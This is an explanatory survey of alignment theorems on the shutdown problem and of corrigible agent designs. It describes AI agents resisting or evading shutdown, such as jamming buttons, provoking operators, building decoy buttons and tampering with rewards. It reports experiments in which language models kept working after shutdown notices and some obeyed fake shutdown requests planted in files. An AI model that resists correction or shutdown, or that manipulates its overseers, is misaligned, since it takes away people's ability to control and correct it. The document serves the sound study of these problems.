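# Impossibility and Possibility Results in AI Alignment Theory

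## What impossibility and possibility results claim

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Much of the work is experimental, but in one branch, alignment theory, researchers try to settle questions by proof. The best-known theorems are negative. Some give conditions under which a useful agent has reason to interfere with its own off-switch. Others show that a person's behaviour does not determine that person's values, or that no procedure can verify every program. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes a growing body of such results and adds to it.

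Companies meanwhile train and release AI systems using methods that carry no guarantee. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that the tools for verifying safety rest on assumptions and rarely compete on performance. Impossibility theorems often prove less than their names suggest, so they may not explain why guarantees are missing.

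### Agents, rewards and computation

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a chess program, a thermostat or a person. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. A simple thermostat's policy is to turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. Developers train the agent to maximise those numbers, or theorists assume that it does. Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, treats reward functions, loss functions, preference orderings and utility functions as equivalent, and calls them a central tool of most machine learning.

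Theorists usually assume that an agent facing uncertain outcomes maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a courier robot can take a safe road worth 6 points or a short cut worth 10 points nine times out of ten and −50 otherwise. The short cut's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the robot takes the safe road.

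A Markov decision process is the standard model for a sequence of choices. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function and, usually, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the earlier history makes no difference once the present state is known. An optimal policy maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. The modeller chooses γ, and that choice can change which policy is optimal. For example, the courier robot might be able to collect a parcel worth 1 point now or walk to a depot and collect one worth 3 points a step later. If γ = 0.9, the depot parcel is worth 2.7 points now, so the optimal policy is to walk to the depot. If γ = 0.2, it is worth only 0.6, so the optimal policy is to collect the 1-point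 parcel.

The remaining terms come from computer science. An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps, such as long division. It runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, for instance n³. Polynomial time is a rough test of whether an algorithm is practical. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, however long the algorithm runs. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. An oracle is a source of answers that is treated as a black box in a proof. For example, an algorithm that summarises reports might ask a person "is this sentence fair to the original?", and the proof would count the question as one step without modelling how the person answers it.

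### The logical form of the claims

Let A and B be sets of conditions and P a property that people want. An impossibility result, or no-go theorem, proves that no system meeting A has P. A possibility result proves that some system meeting B has P. Both results can hold for the same property, provided that the system in the possibility result fails at least one condition in A. The forum post *Are there any impossibility theorems for strong and safe AI* suggests that, given an impossibility theorem for AI that is both strong and safe, one could ask which of its assumptions any safety proposal breaks.

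A is normally a list, so an impossibility result is the claim that A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ and P cannot all hold. The physics review *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) similarly defines no-go theorems as proofs that a set of assumptions conflicts with a theory's predictions, so that at least one assumption must be rejected.

A forest agency wants a hikers' club, a town council and an oil company to decide as a group how much drilling to allow. It makes three demands: the group prefers one plan to another whenever a majority does, each party may rank the plans in any order, and the group's ranking never runs in a circle. The hikers' club ranks no drilling first, then some drilling, then heavy drilling. The town council ranks some drilling first, then heavy drilling, then no drilling. The oil company ranks heavy drilling first, then no drilling, then some drilling, because a small operation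 would lose money. By two votes to one, the group prefers no drilling to some drilling, some drilling to heavy drilling, and heavy drilling to no drilling. This ranking runs in a circle, which violates the third demand, so the three demands are inconsistent.

The agency can drop the requirement that every ranking be allowed. If the plans lie on a scale from less to more drilling, and nobody prefers both ends to the middle, the oil company's ranking is ruled out. If the company instead prefers heavy drilling, then some, then none, some drilling beats each alternative by two votes to one.

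*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) describes a real case of this sort. In the mid-1990s the US Forest Service had to plan land use around a proposed oil and gas lease in the Shoshone National Forest, and the parties involved disagreed. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, that no voting procedure meets a certain short list of fairness conditions, seemed to rule out a fair method. But the legally required environmental impact statement put the plans in a natural order. Freeborn and colleagues argue that a majority winner exists given that order, provided the parties' preferences also follow it, as the oil company's at first did not. They compare the conditions to the dials of a combination lock, since Arrow proved that one combination of conditions fails, just as one setting of the dials may not open the lock.

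Some impossibility results can be avoided by changing any one of several assumptions. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of distributed consensus with one faulty process* that when computers exchange messages with no common timing, every protocol for agreeing on a single bit might run forever, even if only one computer is faulty. Working protocols are known for the synchronous case, in which the computers proceed in step. Lynch (1989) mentions in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* that letting the computers toss coins also avoids the impossibility.

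An impossibility theorem's stated conditions may leave out the assumption that matters. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, gives an example from physics. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the symmetries of space and time combine with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way. The theorem ended most work on the question. Between 1971 and 1974, three groups with other aims found a non-trivial combination, now known as supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted that a Lie algebra represents the symmetries, and the three groups used a more general mathematical structure. None of the groups' first papers mentioned the theorem. Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems help show where to look next and that, at first, they are poor reasons to stop looking.

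That conclusion fits some theorems better than others. Freeborn and colleagues contrast Arrow's theorem with Bell's theorem in quantum physics, whose premises most physicists refuse to give up, and which did undercut the search for the theories it concerns. How much an impossibility result in alignment rules out therefore depends on how hard each premise is to give up. Few people would give up "the agent is useful", but "the agent has a utility function" is easier to drop, and Eckersley's subtitle already recommends dropping it.

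### Four things that go by the name of impossibility

The drilling example is a strict inconsistency. The demands contradict one another, so the agency can resolve the problem only by changing them, not by getting more data or computing power.

Non-identifiability is a different problem, in which the available data and the stated assumptions don't single out one answer. If all we know is that two numbers add up to 10, no method can recover the first number, and hearing the sum again doesn't help. In alignment, the unknown is often what a person values, and the data are the person's choices. Someone who always buys the cheapest coffee may like its taste or may like saving money. There is a right answer, and a new kind of data (such as choices among the same coffees, all at one price) or a further assumption may reveal it.

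Tendency results have the form "most goals lead to X". Suppose a left-hand door leads to two rooms and a right-hand door to one, and the reward for each room is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The best room is then behind the left-hand door with probability 2/3, so most reward functions send an optimal agent left. The result rules out neither door, since a third of the reward functions send the agent right. It also depends on how the rewards are drawn, and developers do not choose goals at random. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines an impossibility theorem as one showing that a given problem cannot be solved as described, and sorts such theorems into five categories. The survey has no category for tendency results, which are not impossibility theorems under its definition.

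Lynch does include lower bounds, which are proofs that a task needs at least a certain amount of time, memory or communication. Sorting is the textbook example. Ten names can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and each question like "does this name come before that one?" can be guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining orders, so any method that relies on such questions needs at least 22 of them in the worst case. Sorting is still possible despite this bound. The bound also applies only to methods that compare items, so it doesn't cover a teacher who sorts exam papers by dropping them into a hundred trays according to their marks, without comparing any two papers.

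### Five strengths of possibility

"Possible" is just as loose. In the weakest sense, a system is possible if its description contains no contradiction. An existence proof goes further and shows that a specific mathematical object fits the description, even if nobody can identify it.

The forum essay *A nonconstructive existence proof of aligned superintelligence* tries to prove that an AI can far exceed human abilities and do what people want. A lookup table lists a response to every input, and a finite circuit can implement such a table. The essay argues that one of the possible tables is the aligned superintelligence. A reader replied that an aligned superintelligence is probably not logically impossible, but that the argument shows no more than that, because a table may well be a circuit without being a superintelligence. Even if the argument succeeds, it yields nothing that anyone could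 build, since a table for inputs of only 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ rows and the observable universe holds roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

An existence claim is also easy to prove if the property is broad enough. In the discussion of another essay, *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, one participant grants that working thermostats are aligned but wants to know whether anyone can guarantee alignment at every level of capability. A proof that nobody can would not rule out aligned thermostats.

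A constructible system comes with a recipe, but the recipe may have little practical use. In an example from Lynch, she and two colleagues had proved that no protocol can deliver messages reliably over a lossy channel with a fixed set of packet labels if the number of packets a message needs in the best case stays below some fixed limit. While trying to remove that assumption, they learned that others had found a protocol that works without the limit. But it uses more and more packets for each later message, so the network keeps getting slower. Lynch uses the term "counterexample algorithms" for algorithms like this, which refute a conjecture but which nobody would run.

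A system is feasible if people can build and run it with an acceptable amount of resources. Theorists usually count any polynomial running time as acceptable, which is a loose standard because it includes impractical running times such as n⁵⁰.

The last strength, reachability by training, matters because developers train a modern AI system's policy rather than writing it out. They adjust the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs score well on training examples. Even if some weights give the desired behaviour and the network needs little compute to run with them, training may produce other weights that score equally well on the examples but behave differently elsewhere. A proof of reachability therefore has to be about the weights that training produces.

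A feasibility proof is a possibility result whose conditions people could plausibly meet in practice, at any scale and with an acceptable amount of resources. The term is modeled on the threshold theorem in quantum computing, which shows that machines made of slightly faulty parts can reliably run computations of any length. In alignment, a feasibility proof would have to show at least that the resources required are acceptable, and for trained systems it would also have to cover the training.

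### From the premises to a real system

An impossibility or possibility theorem proves that its conclusion follows from its premises, but not that those premises hold in the world. Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, recalls a paper from the early 1900s, whose reference he has lost, with a careful proof that no chemical rocket could reach orbit. The physics was correct and the energy figures reasonable, but the proof assumed that a rocket's mass stays constant, when in fact it falls as the rocket burns fuel.

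Possibility results can fail in the same way. In 1984 Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard devised a method of exchanging secret keys whose security proof rested on quantum mechanics. Lipton notes that some real light sources emit several photons where the proof assumed one, which allows an attack the proof did not cover.

Sometimes the premises are true but cover much more than the case at hand. Turing's theorem applies to all programs, but a program whose only loops have fixed bounds must stop. Lipton reports that Terminator, a Microsoft project, has had good success in finding out whether programs can hang an operating system. Similarly, Cuffaro (2015) argues in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* that certain quantum theorems lose their force when the question is which physical systems people can build.

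It is hard to show that a real AI system meets a theorem's assumptions. A theorem about agents that maximise expected reward in a Markov decision process applies to a language model only if somebody can identify the states, rewards and discount factor, and show that the model's behaviour is close enough to optimal for the proof to hold. Training a model on a reward does not prove that the finished model maximises it. Guo (2026) proposes a demanding standard in *The Deterministic Horizon*: an impossibility result becomes a design rule only if engineers can compute where the limit lies from quantities they can observe. Guo's candidates include a limit on reasoning depth, computed from a network's layer count and width, but nobody can tell from those numbers whether the network maximises expected utility.

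## Theorems on why agents resist or seek shutdown

An agent sent to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it does not value its own survival. Several researchers have turned this informal argument into theorems, whose premises determine which agents the argument covers.

### Paying an agent to shut down

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions:

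1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

"Corrigibility" uses the shutdown problem as a test case. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when told to, does not interfere with its shutdown button and is otherwise competent. In the paper's model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. The goal is to combine the two into a single function that meets five conditions. The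 agent should shut down when the button is pressed, have no reason to prevent the press, have no reason to cause it, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise do its normal work.

The obvious combined utility function gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the shutdown button and a fixed utility c for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will accept a loss in its work to make pressing less likely if c is too low, or more likely if c is too high.

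Suppose a warehouse robot's work is worth 10 points if nobody presses its shutdown button, the robot gets c points if somebody does, and the chance of a press is 50%. Jamming the button lowers the value of the work to 9 points and the chance of a press to 10%. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c and jamming it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, so the robot prefers jamming whenever c is below 7.75. The robot could instead provoke the programmers, which also lowers the value of the work to 9 points but raises the chance of a press to 90%. Provoking them is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, so the robot prefers it to leaving the button alone whenever c is above 10.25. Between those values, the robot leaves the button alone. But if jamming and provoking each lower the value of the work by only 0.1 points, that range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. To set c, the programmers would need to know almost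 exactly what the robot's work is worth, and that value changes as the robot has good or bad luck.

Soares and colleagues therefore examine a correction to the agent's utility, recalculated for each action, so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. This agent shuts down on command and will not give up any utility to change the chance of a press. But it also will not give up any utility to make the machines it programs obey the button. And it values each action by the utility it expects if nobody presses the button. Suppose it gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points. But the agent can also build an arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10 points and builds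 it.

These theorems concern particular formulas. Soares and colleagues suspect that no simple combination of the two utility functions works, but they do not prove it.

### Interference without a utility function

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. The first two assume only that the agent has preferences over lotteries, not that it has a utility function. A lottery is a set of possible histories with a probability for each, and a history is a full sequence of states and actions. Given two lotteries, the agent may prefer one, be indifferent, or have a preferential gap, which means that it ranks neither one at least as high as the other. Slightly improving one lottery always breaks indifference but may leave a preferential gap. For example, someone who cannot choose between two careers will probably still be unable to choose if one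 salary goes up by a dollar.

The first theorem is about what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three options. If it chooses Leave, it expects people to press the button with probability g. Prevent lowers the probability to f and Cause raises it to h, so 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. The choice doesn't otherwise affect what happens afterwards, so interfering with the button uses up none of the agent's resources.

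The three theorems draw on nine conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option-set independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which others are available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts what it will choose or get at the next step, and values its present options accordingly | 1 |
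| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | Histories that differ only in the choice of Leave, Prevent or Cause are equally good | 1 |
| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | Moving probability between equally good parts of a lottery makes no difference | 1 |
| Better chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X (and otherwise Y) to a smaller one | 1 |
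| Completeness | The agent has no preferential gaps | 2, 3 |
| Pareto indifference | Histories with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown are equally good | 3 |
| Patience | In some cases the agent gives up utility now for enough utility later, and refuses to give up too much later for a gain now | 3 |

Let U be what the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P what it expects if somebody does. By the first theorem, the agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U.

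The proof begins with the two indifference conditions, which make U and P each equally good whichever option led to them. By backward induction, the agent treats Prevent as P with probability f and U otherwise, Leave as P with probability g and U otherwise, and Cause as P with probability h and U otherwise. If f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the chances of U are 90%, 50% and 10%. By the better-chances condition, an agent that prefers U to P also prefers a larger chance of U, and transitivity links these steps. Thornley separately assumes that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one, so this agent chooses Prevent.

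The strength of the preference does not affect the choice. An agent that finds continuing only slightly better than shutting down still chooses Prevent, even if doing so lowers the chance of a shutdown-button press only from 50% to 49%.

### Discriminating and patient agents

The first theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference between U and P. The second theorem limits how often an agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between two options. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, anything it ranks above X it also ranks above Y, and anything it ranks below X it also ranks below Y.

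Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can find from 0 to 5 facts in either a short history, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. Between histories of the same length, it prefers more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short history and 4 in a long one. It must then prefer 5 facts in a long history to 3 in a short one, and 3 in a short history to 3 in a long one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short history and at most one long history. There are 36 pairs of a short and a long history, and it is indifferent in at most 6 of them, so it has a preference in at least 30.

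Thornley grants that a useful agent need not have preferences this tidy, but still expects that an agent which discriminates between better and worse work will usually also care when it shuts down. However, the theorem concerns the number of possible pairs in which an agent has a preference, so it does not show how often a working agent will face one of them.

It also leaves open whether an agent prefers to be shut down or to keep running. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes intentionally building agents that prefer shutdown, on the grounds that an agent with access to its own off-button would press it instead of gathering resources. Soares and colleagues raise the concern that an agent that cannot reach the button might deliberately cause harm so that people press it.

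In practice interference takes time and energy, so an agent might leave the button alone to save resources. Thornley's third theorem addresses this. It concerns an ordinary history T and a history S that is the same up to some step, at which people press the button and the agent shuts down. If the agent is patient, there is a history T⁺ that it prefers to T, in which it loses some utility early and gains more later. There is also a history T⁻ that it likes less than T, in which it gains utility early and loses more later. By completeness, the agent finds T at least as good as S, or S at least as good as T. If T is at least as good, then by transitivity the agent prefers T⁺ to S, so it accepts an early loss to avoid the shutdown. If S is at least as good, then by transitivity it prefers S to T⁻, so it passes up an early gain to shut down.

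Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and does not care whether an empty step comes before shutdown. It then prefers finding nothing at the first step, 101 facts at the second and shutting down at the third to finding 50 facts at the first and shutting down at the second. It will therefore use the first step to block the button if it can. An agent with discount factor γ makes this trade whenever 101γ > 50, or γ is above about 0.495.

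An agent with γ = 0.4 would leave the button alone here, but it would also turn down any other chance to double its results by waiting one step. More patient agents are more useful, but they will sacrifice more to interfere with the button. Thornley considers training impatient agents and says the key question is whether people can ensure that interfering requires a greater sacrifice than such an agent is willing to make.

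### A no-go result for a single reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, states a broader impossibility result, that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises it meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a certain class of environments. These environments are Markov decision processes in which the agent may see only part of the state. They include an OFF action that leads to a state with zero reward forever, a REWIRE action that fixes every later reward at a constant more than twice the best genuine reward, and some states that people regard as catastrophic but that give the agent a positive reward.

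Most of the result follows from the second addition. If the best genuine reward is 10 per step and γ = 0.9, no policy that avoids tampering can earn more than 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. If REWIRE fixes the reward at 21, tampering earns 210, so an optimal agent tampers as soon as it can. Nayebi assumes that the action exists and that the agent counts the tampered rewards. An agent that judged its plans by the original reward function would gain nothing from REWIRE.

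The other two parts of the proof add less. The agent does not choose OFF because OFF gives no reward and continuing gives some, which resembles the warehouse robot's situation with c set to zero. For the catastrophic states, Nayebi adds a hidden state that gives half the reward from REWIRE and that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe. But REWIRE gives its full reward without a catastrophe, so an agent that can use it has no reason to seek the hidden state.

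Nayebi's solution gives the agent five separate rewards, with obedience weighted above the task, but the agent still maximises one number, their weighted sum. In the single-round game for which Nayebi proves exact corrigibility, the agent can only act, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off, so it has no REWIRE action. Comparing the two results therefore does not show that using a single reward causes the problem.

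### What a request to shut down changes

Thornley treats the theorems as a guide for engineers, since an agent that never interferes with its shutdown must violate at least one condition. Some conditions are hard to give up. An agent without backward induction would not think even one step ahead, and one that violated the better chances condition could hardly choose sensibly under uncertainty. Completeness is a more promising condition to drop, and Thornley's later designs do so.

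The most natural condition to drop is indifference to attempted button manipulation, because developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts this is enough. An agent that has learned not to block a person's path to the button might still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or make copies of itself that ignore the button. It might also interfere despite its dislike if the gain were unusually large.

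Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something nasty it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to shut down if asked. Thorstad adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may request shutdown, and argues that the request changes two things.

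A shutdown request changes the agent's beliefs, because people who urgently ask for a shutdown have probably seen something wrong. Suppose an agent gets 10 points from continuing if there is no disaster, a disaster would lose it 1,000 points, and shutdown is worth 0. If it puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, continuing is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99 points. If the request raises its estimate to 2%, continuing is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2 points, and the agent prefers to shut down. All six conditions of the first theorem can still hold, but the theorem now predicts Cause instead of Prevent. People want Cause after they request a shutdown, but Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem counts it as a failure, while Thorstad's does not.

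The request also becomes part of the history. An agent that cares about people's wishes is not indifferent between a history in which it obeys a request and one in which it resists. It therefore violates indifference to attempted button manipulation, so the first theorem no longer applies.

A defender of the theorem can reply that both changes depend on what the agent cares about. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that maximises people's internal satisfaction and is unsure which drugs produce most of it. Its programmers may expect to correct it by telling it that they are unhappy, but this gives it no reason to stop drugging people, so it resists being turned off. Thorstad accepts that the objection does not apply to agents with little concern for human preferences, but says that defenders must argue for the assumption that agents will be like this. That assumption is much stronger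 than the claim that agents will sometimes fail to do what people want, particularly if the question is whether they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

A second reply is that an agent may dislike disobeying requests but have no objection to preventing them, for instance by hiding the behaviour that would prompt one. Thorstad's change to the model covers what happens after a request, so it gives less reassurance about this case.

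The objection leaves Thornley's proof intact. The dispute is over what trained agents actually care about, which the proof cannot settle.

### Shutdown experiments on language models

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems. The models ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

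Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was also told to comply even if this interrupted the task, and fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

In a reanalysis that Thorstad also reports, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind told three leading models that the way to shut themselves down was to keep fetching problems, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, which would be unlikely to reassure an agent determined to survive.

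The first theorem fits the original runs, in which models told to finish a task behaved as if they preferred to continue, and interfered. The runs with clearer instructions fit Thorstad's point that a request can reverse that preference. Those runs also suggest that developers can remove this kind of interference fairly easily, at least in current models. But the successful instructions mentioned this specific kind of interference, and Thornley is concerned about kinds that nobody thought to mention.

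Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested a wider range of situations. They took recordings of agents at work, inserted a shutdown request partway through and observed how a model responded. They ran 63,000 tests, one for each combination of seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six kinds of request and ten positions in the recording. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks).

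In a smaller set of runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also planted fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their work, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
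| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be caution about who is asking. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of unsigned shutdown requests, never ignored a genuine one when it could check the signature, and stopped for only one of the fake requests. Thorstad's argument from belief also applies only if the agent believes the request is real, because otherwise the request doesn't change its estimate of the danger.

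In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature, so doubt does not explain every case. In a quarter of the non-compliant responses, the model gave the task's priority as its reason, the motive the coffee argument predicts. In another 18.5%, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, so these responses look more like mistakes than resistance. Biyani and colleagues caution that the reasons a model gives may not be its actual motives.

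The tests also measure only what a model does after a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would count as fully compliant. All the goals came from the assigned task, and a model with goals acquired in training might resist more. None of these experiments tests whether a model's preferences are complete or transitive, properties that the second and third theorems require.

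## Agent designs proved to accept shutdown

Several researchers have designed agents that violate a premise of the shutdown theorems, and proved how these agents behave. The designs violate different premises and have different drawbacks.

### Learning as though nobody interrupts

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong consider a robot that operators repeatedly interrupt while it learns, temporarily deciding what it does. The robot might learn to avoid the places where operators step in. A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if the robot still ends up with the policy that would be best without interruptions.

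Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, is not. The two differ in how they estimate the value of an action. Q-learning adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action available next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for 6 points or go out to the yard, where carrying a box back earns 10 points and coming back empty earns nothing. On half of its trips, an operator makes it come back empty. Q-learning values the trip at 10 points, because carrying a box is the best action in the yard. Sarsa averages the two outcomes, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so a robot using it learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by making it use the action the robot would have taken without the interruption.

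The Q-learning robot violates backward induction because it predicts that it will take its own best action next, even when an operator is likely to intervene. It therefore sees no benefit in locking the operator out, but it also has no incentive to keep the button working. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) raises this problem for earlier designs by Armstrong, whose agents act as if shutdown will never happen. Such agents also start long projects when people will probably shut them down before the projects produce any benefit.

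The proof also requires the robot to keep trying every action in every state, so operators cannot interrupt it too often. In addition, an interruption must change the robot's action, not its surroundings. If the operator picked the robot up and carried it indoors, a robot using Q-learning would learn to avoid this as it would any other obstacle.

### Deferring to a person who knows better

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows its own utility function. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what the person wants. It can act, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

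Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth 10 points to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, a person who knows the action's value will allow it only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points. In general, if the action's value is U, deferring to a person who knows U is worth the expected value of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or of switching off. Deferring is strictly better than both if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

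The result weakens if people make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly at rate e, deferring is worth 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e. This is more than the 1 point that acting is worth only if e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The limit falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 points and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it defers only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that has learned a lot about someone therefore has less reason to let that person overrule it.

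Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a robot learning from the choices of a boundedly rational person stays under supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about the person's utility. A standard neural network that outputs a single best estimate does not do this. Training data for language models can make the problem worse, because companies usually ask people which of two answers is better and don't let them say that they can't compare the two. People who can't compare them may answer differently on different days, and the robot will then underestimate how rational they are.

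Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives two reasons why an uncertain robot might still not defer. First, it might not value learning. The case for deferring assumes that free information never lowers expected utility, which holds for agents that maximise expected utility and update their beliefs in the standard way. An agent with a different attitude to risk may prefer to decide without the information. Second, the robot might not be certain that deferring will teach it the person's actual preferences.

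Andrew Garber and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that even a perfectly rational person may not be enough if the person and the robot have different information. Suppose a shop has one cake left, and a shopping robot can see whether it is chocolate or lemon. Its owner knows whether Ann or Ben is coming to tea. All four combinations are equally likely, and the robot can ask "shall I buy it?" but cannot describe the cake. Buying it has these values:

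| Cake | Ann is coming | Ben is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 10 | −10 |
| Lemon | −2 | 10 |

If the robot always asks, the owner doesn't know which cake the question is about, and the best average result is 2 points. If it asks only about chocolate cakes, the owner can tell from the question that the cake is chocolate and answer correctly, which is worth 5 points on average. The robot then buys lemon cakes without asking, for an average of 4. This plan averages 4.5 points overall, the best available, but the robot buys a lemon cake when Ann is coming, which the owner would have stopped. Nayebi also notes a result of Garber and colleagues that telling the person more, or the robot less, can make the robot less likely to wait.

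### Having no preference about how long to run

Thornley proposes dropping completeness by training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). A trajectory is Thornley's term for a history, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST-agent prefers some five-step trajectories to others, but has no preference between any five-step trajectory and any six-step one, however good or bad either is. "Preference" here describes behaviour, so the agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

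Such an agent need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. A competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so resisting only changes the probability of each length. Its options are therefore lotteries that each give some chance to the same set of lengths, and POST allows preferences between such lotteries.

The proof also assumes that an agent with no preference among several outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. In Thornley's example, a customer who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally will not bribe the ice-cream seller to bias the spin. Given POST and a few milder conditions, the agent has no preference between a lottery over short trajectories and a lottery over long ones. The agent therefore never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths, a property that Thornley calls neutrality.

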